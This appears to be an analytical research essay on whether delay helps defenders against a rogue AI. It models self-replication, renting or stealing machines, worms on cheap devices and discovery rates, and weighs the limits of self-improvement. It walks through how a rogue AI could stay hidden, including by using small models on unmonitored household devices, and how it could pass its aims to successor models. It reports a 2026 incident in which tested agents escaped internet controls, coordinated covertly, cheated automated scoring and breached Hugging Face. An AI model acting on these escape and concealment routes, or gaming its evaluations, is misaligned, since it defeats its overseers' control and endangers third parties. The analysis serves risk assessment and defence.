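Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates a contest between two economic blocs, in which copying can close a gap and self-reinforcing technology can widen it. The model separately tracks the gaps in AI quality, AI use and hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, and the simulation then runs for 20 years. In about a fifth of the runs, the conditions led back towards parity. Technology reinforced itself in 96% of the runs in which one bloc's income reached a hundred times the other's. In the other 4%, the leader got there mostly by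 reinvesting its higher income in hardware.

These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the inputs Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew the parameter that decides whether a technology lead feeds on itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight values were positive by assumption. The model also assumes that AI stays under control, but its results on timing are more useful here. Sytsma tested policies that begin only once the leader is five times as rich as the follower. The strongest package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only about 12% of cases with it. Defenders who let a self-improving AI get that far ahead might be in the follower's position.

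### When both sides grow equally

Time can favour one side even when both grow at the same rate. In the catch-up formula, equal growth changes nothing, because the ratio of the two sides' strengths stays the same. But *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the same ratio can produce different results depending on how large both sides are.

They describe a conflict with a function that takes what each side invests and gives the success that the attacker can expect. They then ask what happens when both investments rise together. In their main example, an attacker and a defender search the same software for flaws. A flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses is a "zero day", which the attacker can use to break in. If the software contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the expected number of zero days is

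min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N,

where A is the attacker's effort and D the defender's. The first factor is how many flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort. With one unit of effort each, the attacker can expect to hold 0.9 zero days, meaning flaws it has found and the defender has not. That number peaks at 2.5 with five units each and falls to zero with ten, because the defender has then found every flaw. At low effort the two sides tend to find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero days, but at high effort the defender has missed few flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

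The pattern is the same when the defenders are much stronger. Suppose the software has 10,000 flaws and the defenders always search a thousand times as hard as the rogue AI. When the defenders' effort is 1,000 and the AI's is 1, the AI can expect 0.9 zero days. With 5,000 and 5 it can expect 2.5, and with 10,000 and 10 it gets none, the same results as before. If the defenders are still far from finding every flaw, equal growth on both sides makes the AI more dangerous for a while, and waiting helps the defenders only if they can get past the point where the AI's expected number of zero days peaks.

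Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions. A small army can't guard a whole border, so the attacker concentrates on a gap. They mention the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany avoided in 1940 by going through Belgium. France had left that part of the border open partly because of cost, so doubling the resources on both sides might have helped France.

The pattern holds only if there are a finite number of weak points, the defender can eventually cover them all, and covering a point stops attacks there. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If each interceptor has a one-in-two chance of destroying its target and every missile that isn't destroyed hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits on average, while twenty against twenty produce ten. A defender could in theory fill the air with interceptors, but they would get in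 each other's way. Deception by a rogue AI may be a similar case, because it is hard to see how defenders could protect everyone who might be tricked. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave such attacks to future work.

AI may bring defenders closer to finding every vulnerability in their software. According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. But most organisations can't match Mozilla. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which covers organisations that lag in security, starts from the finding that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. These organisations are probably still on the part of the curve where growth on both sides helps the attacker.

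Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. But new code brings new flaws, so defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The second assumption may be too pessimistic, because two sides that use similar tools will often find the same flaws, which helps the defender. A rogue AI copied from the defenders' own model would be an extreme case, at least until it changed itself.

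Defenders must also repair the flaws they find. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* argues that AI discovery helps only those defenders who can process the findings and ship the repairs. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) makes a similar point with a model in which flaws appear, wait for repair and disappear once patched. In that model, the expected number of break-ins stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both discovery and patching, because a few flaws wait unusually long and attract an enormous number of attacks in the meantime. The slower of discovery and patching therefore sets the limit, so a developer that doubles its rate of discovery every few months may gain little if its customers install updates at the old pace.

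### An attacker that need not catch up

Different measures of strength can give different answers about whom time favours. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use the term "offense-defense balance" for the cost of attacks, the damage they do, their difficulty and the power to coerce. The defenders could be gaining on a rogue AI in computing power while losing ground in response speed. One would then need to know which of the two decided the outcome to say whom time favoured.

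A more serious problem is that the AI may need only a fixed capability, such as the ability to design a dangerous pathogen. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observes that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed by a somewhat weaker one. It adds that the leader may have little advantage left when a field approaches a ceiling on performance.

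If the AI has to become F times stronger to gain the capability, it needs

T_A × log₂(F)

months, and the defenders' growth doesn't appear in the formula at all. Suppose F is 1,000 and the AI doubles every four months. It gets there after 40 months, even if the defenders double every two months and their lead over it grows a thousandfold in the meantime. They can still prevent this by finding the AI first, or by using their growth to raise F, for example by making the ingredients of a pathogen harder to buy. With a discovery rate of 0.05 and no such measures, the AI has the same 14% chance of getting there as the attacker that had to catch up with them.

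## How a rogue AI could gather resources before it is found

A rogue AI's doubling time and discovery rate depend on how easily it can get what it needs outside its developer's computers: a copy of itself, machines to run on, money or stolen access to get more machines, and a way to avoid attention. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether models can do several of these things, mostly by telling them to. Models may behave differently without such instructions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself of its own accord.

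### Making a copy

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a rogue AI built on one doesn't need to steal them. Developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights private, and a model that serves customers over the internet normally can't access its own weights.

This limits what we can conclude from a 2026 experiment by Palisade Research, a security research lab. The lab told AI agents (models that use tools and work through a task in many steps) to break into another computer and start a working AI there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% in a year. Agents based on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models couldn't access their own, so they installed Qwen instead. The 81% rate was for Claude Opus 4.6, so it shows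 that a leading model can often break into a weakly defended machine and set up an AI on it, but not that it could take its own weights from its developer.

A rogue Claude that spread in this way would be making copies of a model trained by another company, not of itself. The copies might follow its instructions, but they would not necessarily share its aims.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the steps of replication separately, using a set of tests called RepliBench. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computers, and worst at installing themselves on the new machines and staying there. The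 institute thinks they would probably fail in real conditions, because the tests are simplified and a real AI would have to complete the steps in sequence without being detected.

Having to succeed at several stages in a row lowers an AI's odds considerably. If it has a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it gets through all four only 13% of the time. But it can try again after a failure if the failure doesn't expose it. A cloud provider may refuse a payment without suspecting anything, whereas a clumsy break-in could start an investigation.

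### Finding machines to run on

The largest models can run only in data centres, where their operators can monitor them and switch them off. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some of these models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. A model with a few billion parameters can run on much cheaper hardware, without a company controlling it.

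Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested how cheap that hardware can be. Its researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, or about $825 in total. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it, though slowly.

In a separate experiment, the researchers put an AI "worm", a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, on one of eight simulated devices and told it to spread. Among the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, reaching all eight devices in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*,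 estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They add that, unlike ordinary malware, an AI can work out how to use an unfamiliar device. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI running on eight of nine types of hardware.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, rejects Anthropic's conclusion. Nolan quotes him pointing out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to machines with ordinary security. They matter less for unprotected devices, and Nolan notes that some household devices are insecure. The experiment doesn't show how many of those devices such a worm could enter, so the estimate for the end of 2026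 concerns a skill and doesn't predict when an outbreak would happen.

AI models small enough to run on almost any computer are among the weaker ones. A rogue AI as capable as the best models would need powerful data-centre processors, which are scarcer than ordinary computers and usually better guarded. If it used a small model instead, it could run many copies, but none of them could do the work of the original.

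### Renting computers

An AI that rents machines has to earn enough to pay for them. Suppose each copy costs *c* a month to run and earns *e*, and the AI spends all its income on next month's machines. The number of copies then multiplies by *e*/*c* every month. If a copy earns 10% more than it costs, the number doubles in a little over seven months. Defenders who double their resources every four months would outgrow such an AI. Each copy would have to earn 19% more than it costs for the AI to keep pace with them, and 41% more for it to double every two months.

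The AI's profit margin probably shrinks as it grows. The first copies can take the best-paid work or the easiest frauds, and later ones have to compete with them. They also compete with lawful AI services, which can advertise openly. Renting machines also creates records, and a provider that becomes suspicious can close the account. The AI would then lose all its machines there at once.

But an AI that moves money may stand out less than it used to. The UK AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let the AI carry out transactions itself.

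### Taking computers

Stolen machines cost no rent, and an AI might acquire them much faster than it could earn the money for them. Palisade built a simulation using the speed and success rate measured in its tests, and assumed that every copy goes on to attack more machines. In it, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Another twelve hours at that pace would bring the total to 169 million. The simulation assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and Palisade describes its result as an upper limit. The test machines had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. A real rogue AI would have to find vulnerable computers powerful enough to run it.

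Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to spread far more slowly, with a doubling time of days, but that is still much faster than the two to four months in the earlier examples. Starting from 15 boxes and doubling every four days, an AI would hold a million boxes after about 64 days. With a discovery rate of 0.05 a month, the survival formula gives it a 90% chance of getting that far unnoticed.

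A million boxes would run about 67,000 slow copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. It is hard to say how that compares with the defenders' strength, but Vermeer points out that a rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered devices and overcome their defences, while an AI working for the defenders could have entire data centres. Scattered devices are also poorly suited to the heavy computing that AI research requires, so a rogue AI could spread widely without becoming much more capable.

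### Staying hidden

A rogue AI may be detected when it copies itself because the model files are so large. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, compares sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine to walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain". At that size, 13,000 copies would mean 1.3 million gigabytes of traffic. O'Reilly also calls the researchers' test environments "soft jelly" and thinks that even a medium level of monitoring could make the results look much less frightening.

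His objection is strongest for large models inside companies. The 15 TV boxes had a total of 60 gigabytes of memory, so the model they ran was smaller than that. Few households monitor what their television downloads. An AI trying to stay hidden therefore has another reason to use small models and cheap devices.

The discovery rate still rises with the AI's size. Suppose each machine it holds has a chance *q* per month of leading someone to it. The discovery rate *h* is then *q* times the number of machines. If the AI doubles every *T* months, its chance of still being hidden has fallen to 37% by the time it holds about

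0.69 / (*q* × *T*)

machines, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Let *q* be one in 100,000. An AI that doubles every two months reaches this point at about 35,000 machines, and one that doubles every four days reaches it at about 520,000. The faster AI is fifteen times larger because people have had less time to notice each machine. To stay hidden up to the same size, an AI that spreads at half the speed has to make each machine half as conspicuous.

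### Clausewitz's seven causes applied to software

Clausewitz's seven causes of a weakening attack, which Bibliomania's *Decreasing Force of the Attack* reproduces, fit some ways of spreading better than others.

An invading army must occupy the country it takes. A rogue AI has a similar burden with machines it rents, because it must keep paying to hold them, but mostly not with machines it steals, which need no separate force to guard them.

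A complete copy of a rogue AI on one machine can run without the others, so it has no supply lines to guard. But a model split across 15 machines stops when any of them drops out, unless it has spares. If each machine is online 95% of the time and they fail independently, all 15 are online together only 46% of the time.

*Losses and sickness.* Owners unplug and reset their devices, and defenders delete what they find. An army needs months to replace trained soldiers, while software only has to make another copy, so the outcome depends on whether copies appear faster than they vanish. If *r* is the AI's growth rate without losses and *l* is the rate at which it loses copies, its doubling time is

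0.69 / (*r* − *l*).

An AI that would double every four days if it lost no copies has an *r* of about 17% a day. If it loses 10% of its copies a day, it doubles every nine and a half days, and if it loses more than 17%, it shrinks. Defenders can therefore defeat it without finding every copy, as long as they keep removing copies faster than it makes them. Its growth also slows once vulnerable machines become scarce, so defenders can then remove copies at a lower rate and still shrink it.

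*Distance from depots.* One of Palisade's Qwen agents moved between computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per successful jump. Crossing a border was as easy for it as moving within a region. Palisade expects borders to hinder the people trying to shut it down, who would have to deal with several legal systems, so distance would weaken the defenders.

A rogue AI can usually ignore a well-defended bank, unless it needs something the bank has. A security company that hunts for copies of it on other people's machines would be a greater threat, but the AI has no obvious way to shut the company in, as an army would in a siege.

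*Relaxation of efforts.* Software doesn't get tired, and it may even improve as it spreads. Armies lose experience when veterans die, but a model can pass some of its experience on to later copies. In Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and the success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

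A rogue AI could lose its allies, including human helpers, cloud providers, and perhaps other AI models that it sets up but doesn't fully control.

Several of the causes Clausewitz gives for an attack losing strength would weaken an invader even if the defender did very little. An AI on stolen machines loses strength mainly when someone removes its copies or fixes the security flaws that let them in. Waiting alone would therefore weaken it much less than Russia's roads and climate weakened Napoleon's army.

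### How long discovery took in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability on OpenAI's computers got past the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. This is the best-documented case for measuring how long discovery takes. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives the dates of the break-in and the response, and *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam) describes the earlier signs.

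| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents begin leaving notes for each other on an internal software server |
| Late May | Agents find a way to reach the internet |
| Early July | OpenAI takes the compromised server offline and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents start rebuilding their message board by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 Hugging Face machines and download four private code repositories |
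| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

OpenAI detected the activity six to eight days after the break-in, but about seven weeks after agents first found a way onto the internet. If the average time to discovery were a week, *h* would be about 4 a month, and if it were seven weeks, *h* would be about 0.6. Both rates are far above the 0.05 in the earlier examples, and at either one an AI that needed 40 months would have practically no chance of surviving.

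A fast-spreading AI could gain much more from the same delay. One that doubled every four days would grow more than threefold in a week and about 5,000-fold in seven weeks, if it didn't run out of machines.

These rates are also weak evidence about a rogue AI that is trying to hide. The agents were running on OpenAI's own computers, where the company could inspect what they had done. Delays can be measured only for incidents that people have discovered, so the figures leave out any AI that nobody has found. A single case also can't establish an average. But *h* could be higher elsewhere, because OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards for the test. OpenAI says the guardrails on its released products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

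OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test, and the agents were not shown to be building up strength for a takeover. According to Shivam, many of them believed their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scoring. An independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that received assignments often passed on parts of the work.

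The incident does show that many agents can divide up work without human direction, as a spreading AI would need to. When OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, it closed one route, but the activity continued. So an outage that engineers repair without learning its full cause doesn't count towards *h*.

### What defenders can do after discovery

Defenders can end the danger most easily if they discover the AI while it still runs in a few places that they control. Once it has spread, even a nearly complete clean-up may not last. If defenders delete 99.9% of 13,000 copies, 13 remain. If those copies double every four days, there will be 13,000 again in about 40 days, unless the defenders have repaired the weaknesses that let them spread.

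Vermeer chose his three options (an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI) because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to use them alone and at short notice. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks they are probably essential to any overall strategy. An AI running on household devices wouldn't depend on any data centre, so cutting the power to one would be less useful.

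Defenders could create an electromagnetic pulse by exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-protected targets. The pulse could also wreck the power grid, which the defenders would need in order to keep fighting. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and respond with their own nuclear weapons. If the AI had backups or shielded machines, the attack could leave it in a better position than the people it threatened.

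Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very disruptive, because factories, banks, emergency services and armed forces all depend on it. The internet also has few central points that a government could switch off. Twelve organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Disabling those servers would make most name look-ups fail after about a day, when the temporary copies of the records on other computers expired. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

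Physical disconnection would be more reliable, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, over 600 existing or planned undersea cables, and many private links. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. This would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but it would not delete them, and people would have to organise the search for the remaining copies without the internet.

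Vermeer's third option is to use AI against AI. One version would spread across computers and take up their capacity so that the rogue system couldn't use it. Another, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. He considers these tools more promising than the other two options, but also highly speculative. They would need advanced hacking skills, and a hunter free enough to beat a rogue AI might be hard for people to control. Restrictions would make the hunter safer but might make it too weak to win. Vermeer suggests that its access to data centres might make up for that weakness.

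Vermeer doubts that any of these options would work reliably, so he puts most weight on prevention and on planning before a crisis. If governments and companies have already agreed on what each will do, they can use fast local measures instead of a single drastic one. Such agreements take a long time to negotiate, and a rogue AI that doubles every few days would leave almost no time to do so after it is discovered.

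## Whether self-improvement would let a rogue AI outgrow its opponents

A rogue AI that can't get more computers could still grow stronger by making better use of the ones it has. If it finds a way to run twice as many copies of itself on the same machines, it has twice as many researchers looking for the next improvement. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this feedback loop could produce accelerating progress without new hardware, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Their analysis starts once AI can do every task in software research. Developers can use the same loop and have far more hardware, so a rogue AI gains on them only if its loop runs faster than theirs.

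### How the loop works

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with imaginary AI researchers who write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. Ideas then get harder to find, so each doubling takes more papers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half. Progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings take two months, then one and a half, then just over one. If this pattern continued without interruption, the number of AIs would become infinite after eight months.

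The two outcomes divide at the point where each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last, because the number of researchers has doubled too. Eth and Davidson express this with the returns parameter r, which is how many times software capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. With twice as many researchers, it takes

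2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In the earlier equation for accelerating growth, s equals 1 − 1/r, as long as twice as many researchers do twice as much.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
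|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% longer | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months |

Self-improvement that eventually fizzles out can still be fast at first. With r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, part of which comes from new hardware.

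### Estimates of the returns parameter

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson take most of their figures from the research institute Epoch AI, whose central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that frequent measurements of software progress are rare.

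Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. They think r could be up to twice as high once they count improvements made on top of better training, such as methods that let a model think faster. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. That gives them a best guess of about 1 to 4, which they cut to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware was also growing during the historical progress. These adjustments rest more on judgement than measurement, and the final range extends a factor of two either side of 1.

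A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. It also estimates that as soon as AI took over the research, software would improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to about three weeks. This first jump doesn't depend on r, so developers could pull far ahead of a rogue AI that had little hardware, even if their own progress later slowed.

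*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall on both sides of 1. It argues that the data on research effort and results are too poor to settle the question.

### Why research may need more computing power

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI a test usually means training a model. A million AI researchers who share the same data centres can think of many more experiments than they can run. If experiments limit progress, adding researchers will eventually achieve almost nothing.

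The historical estimates of r may hide this problem because computing power grew along with the research workforce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year, while the total number of AI chips, adjusted for performance, grew about 3.3-fold. If the chips were responsible for much of the progress, an estimate that attributes all of it to staff will be too high. Eth and Davidson add that each increase in hardware may have made new easy ideas available, which would run out if the hardware stayed fixed.

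Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They combine research computing power K and labour L into a single research effort,

F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on computing power and σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

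Suppose γ is one half and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input. If σ is 2, a hundred times as much labour raises research effort about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, the same increase almost doubles research effort, and no amount of labour could fully double it.

When σ is above 1, progress still accelerates if r is above 1. When σ is below 1, it accelerates only if discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that human researchers alone would cause an explosion, a condition Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

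Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore infer that σ is 2.58, which makes computing power and labour strong substitutes.

They then repeated the analysis, measuring computing power by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. On this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

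Neither result is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, which suggests a very different ratio. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also depends on how they calculate computing prices. With one alternative method it falls to 0.89, which would make the two inputs complements rather than substitutes.

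### Could AI get more from each experiment?

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why fixed hardware might not stop the self-improvement loop. Better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same machines can run more experiments. AI researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and analyse every result in depth. They could also work on things that need little computing, such as the instructions and tools around a model. And they could learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

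In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because the same advances make the frontier models more powerful. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the size gives researchers a thousand times as many useful experiments, but only once. For these replies to succeed, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, or progress would still run into the limit. So the disagreement is partly about whether AI could keep improving at this skill, but the historical data come from human researchers.

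### The time each round takes

Even with plenty of computing power, developers need time to train each new model. Eth and Davidson think training could get faster as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises 30-fold, developers could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how much the growth depends on the generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on them do the work. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings become infinitely fast after four years, but only because the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each round takes at least a day,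 growth can still be enormous but never becomes infinite, however large the improvement in each round.

Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum. In that case, progress would accelerate for a while, continue at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off. Some self-improvement loops, such as an AI rewriting the software that connects it to its tools, take only seconds, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

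A minimum generation time would also limit how far a leader can get ahead. Accelerating growth increases the ratio between a large party's size and a small one's, but that ratio stops rising if both reach the same steady growth rate. A rogue AI would still need enough hardware to complete each generation as quickly as its opponents.

Ord doesn't conclude that self-improvement is safe. A tenfold speed-up without any further acceleration would still bring ten years of progress every year.

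### How far the loop had closed by autumn 2026

AI systems already do part of the research at leading developers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The figures don't measure how much faster the research went.

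Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate that effect, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They calculate that progress would accelerate without more people or hardware if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since developers introduced coding agents is about 9% a point, based on how much AI engineers reportedly gain from these tools. That is about three-fifths of the threshold, but they see ample evidence that the feedback loop had been getting stronger. They also found no public data on how much computing power developers spend on running AI researchers, so an estimate above or below 15% should be treated with caution.

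Even a reading above 15% could reflect a temporary spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Unlimited progress on that one would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, so it might speed up coding and optimising algorithms but contribute little to other parts of research. Ord similarly argues that, without strong assumptions about the shape of future growth, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

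*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) focuses on the research tasks that only humans can do. In its model, better software lets AI do more research with the same computing power and also shrinks the share of tasks that still need a human. Because the tasks are complements, the ones left to humans limit what the rest can contribute. The model leaves out limits on experiments, so it doesn't settle the dispute that Whitfill and Wu tried to resolve.

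### A rogue AI outside the laboratories

A rogue AI outside the laboratories would probably have only a sliver of a leading laboratory's computing power. Ord sets out an equation that shows what this does to its progress. If C is computing power and A is the efficiency of the software, the growth rate of A is

δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β),

where δ is a constant, λ is how well research effort adds up, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they duplicate so much of each other's work that progress is only 41% faster.

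Suppose the AI escapes with the same software as the laboratory but a thousandth of the computing power. Its software then improves 1,000 times more slowly than the laboratory's if λ is 1, and about 32 times more slowly if λ is 0.5. The table shows how long the AI's first doubling takes if the laboratory's takes a month.

| The AI's share of the laboratory's computing power | First doubling if λ is 1 | First doubling if λ is 0.5 |
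|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10 months | 3 months |
| A hundredth | 8 years | 10 months |
| A thousandth | 83 years | 32 months |

These shares are assumptions, but the AI falls behind whenever its share is less than one. If r is above 1, the laboratory also reaches runaway growth sooner, by the same factor of 32 or 1,000. If r is below 1, both sides' growth slows, but the laboratory still increases its lead. With λ at 0.5 and a discovery rate of 0.05 a month, an AI with a thousandth of the computing power has about a 20% chance of staying hidden until its first doubling.

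In practice the AI's position may be worse. With a thousandth of the laboratory's computing power, it would need about 167 years for a training run that takes the laboratory two months, if its scattered machines could do the work at all. It would have to rely on small experiments and better tools, and Ord expects the improvements from these to run out early. If computing power and labour are complements, the shortage of experiments would limit the AI long before it limited the laboratory. As long as some research tasks still need people, the AI would also have to hire or deceive someone to do them, while the laboratory already has staff.

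The laboratories also keep adding hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these trends double effective computing power about every three months. A rogue AI would have to improve faster than that to catch up, and it would start without the hardware that makes this pace possible.

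An outside AI therefore has little reason to expect self-improvement to make waiting worthwhile, as long as its opponents keep improving their own AI and using it for defence. Under those conditions, self-improvement supports Clausewitz's premise that time helps the defender. The AI would do better to take more machines or steal the laboratories' latest software. Even without catching up, it could become dangerous if it needed only one or two more doublings to acquire a particular skill.

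### A rogue AI inside the leading laboratory

A rogue AI working as a researcher inside a laboratory benefits when the laboratory adds computers and makes its AI more capable. If the rogue AI helps train the next model, it may be able to pass its aims on to that model. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it.

This can weaken the defenders even if the rogue AI's share of the AI systems' work stays the same. Suppose a laboratory's human staff can do 1,000 units of skilled work and its AI systems 100, of which a tenth comes from copies that share the rogue AI's aims. The defenders have 1,090 units against 10, or 109 to 1. If better software makes all the AI systems a hundred times as productive, the defenders have 10,000 units against 1,000. Their advantage drops to 10 to 1 because most of their initial capacity came from human staff,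 whose output did not grow. If the rogue AI has meanwhile spread its aims to every AI system, the defenders have only the human staff's 1,000 units against 10,000.

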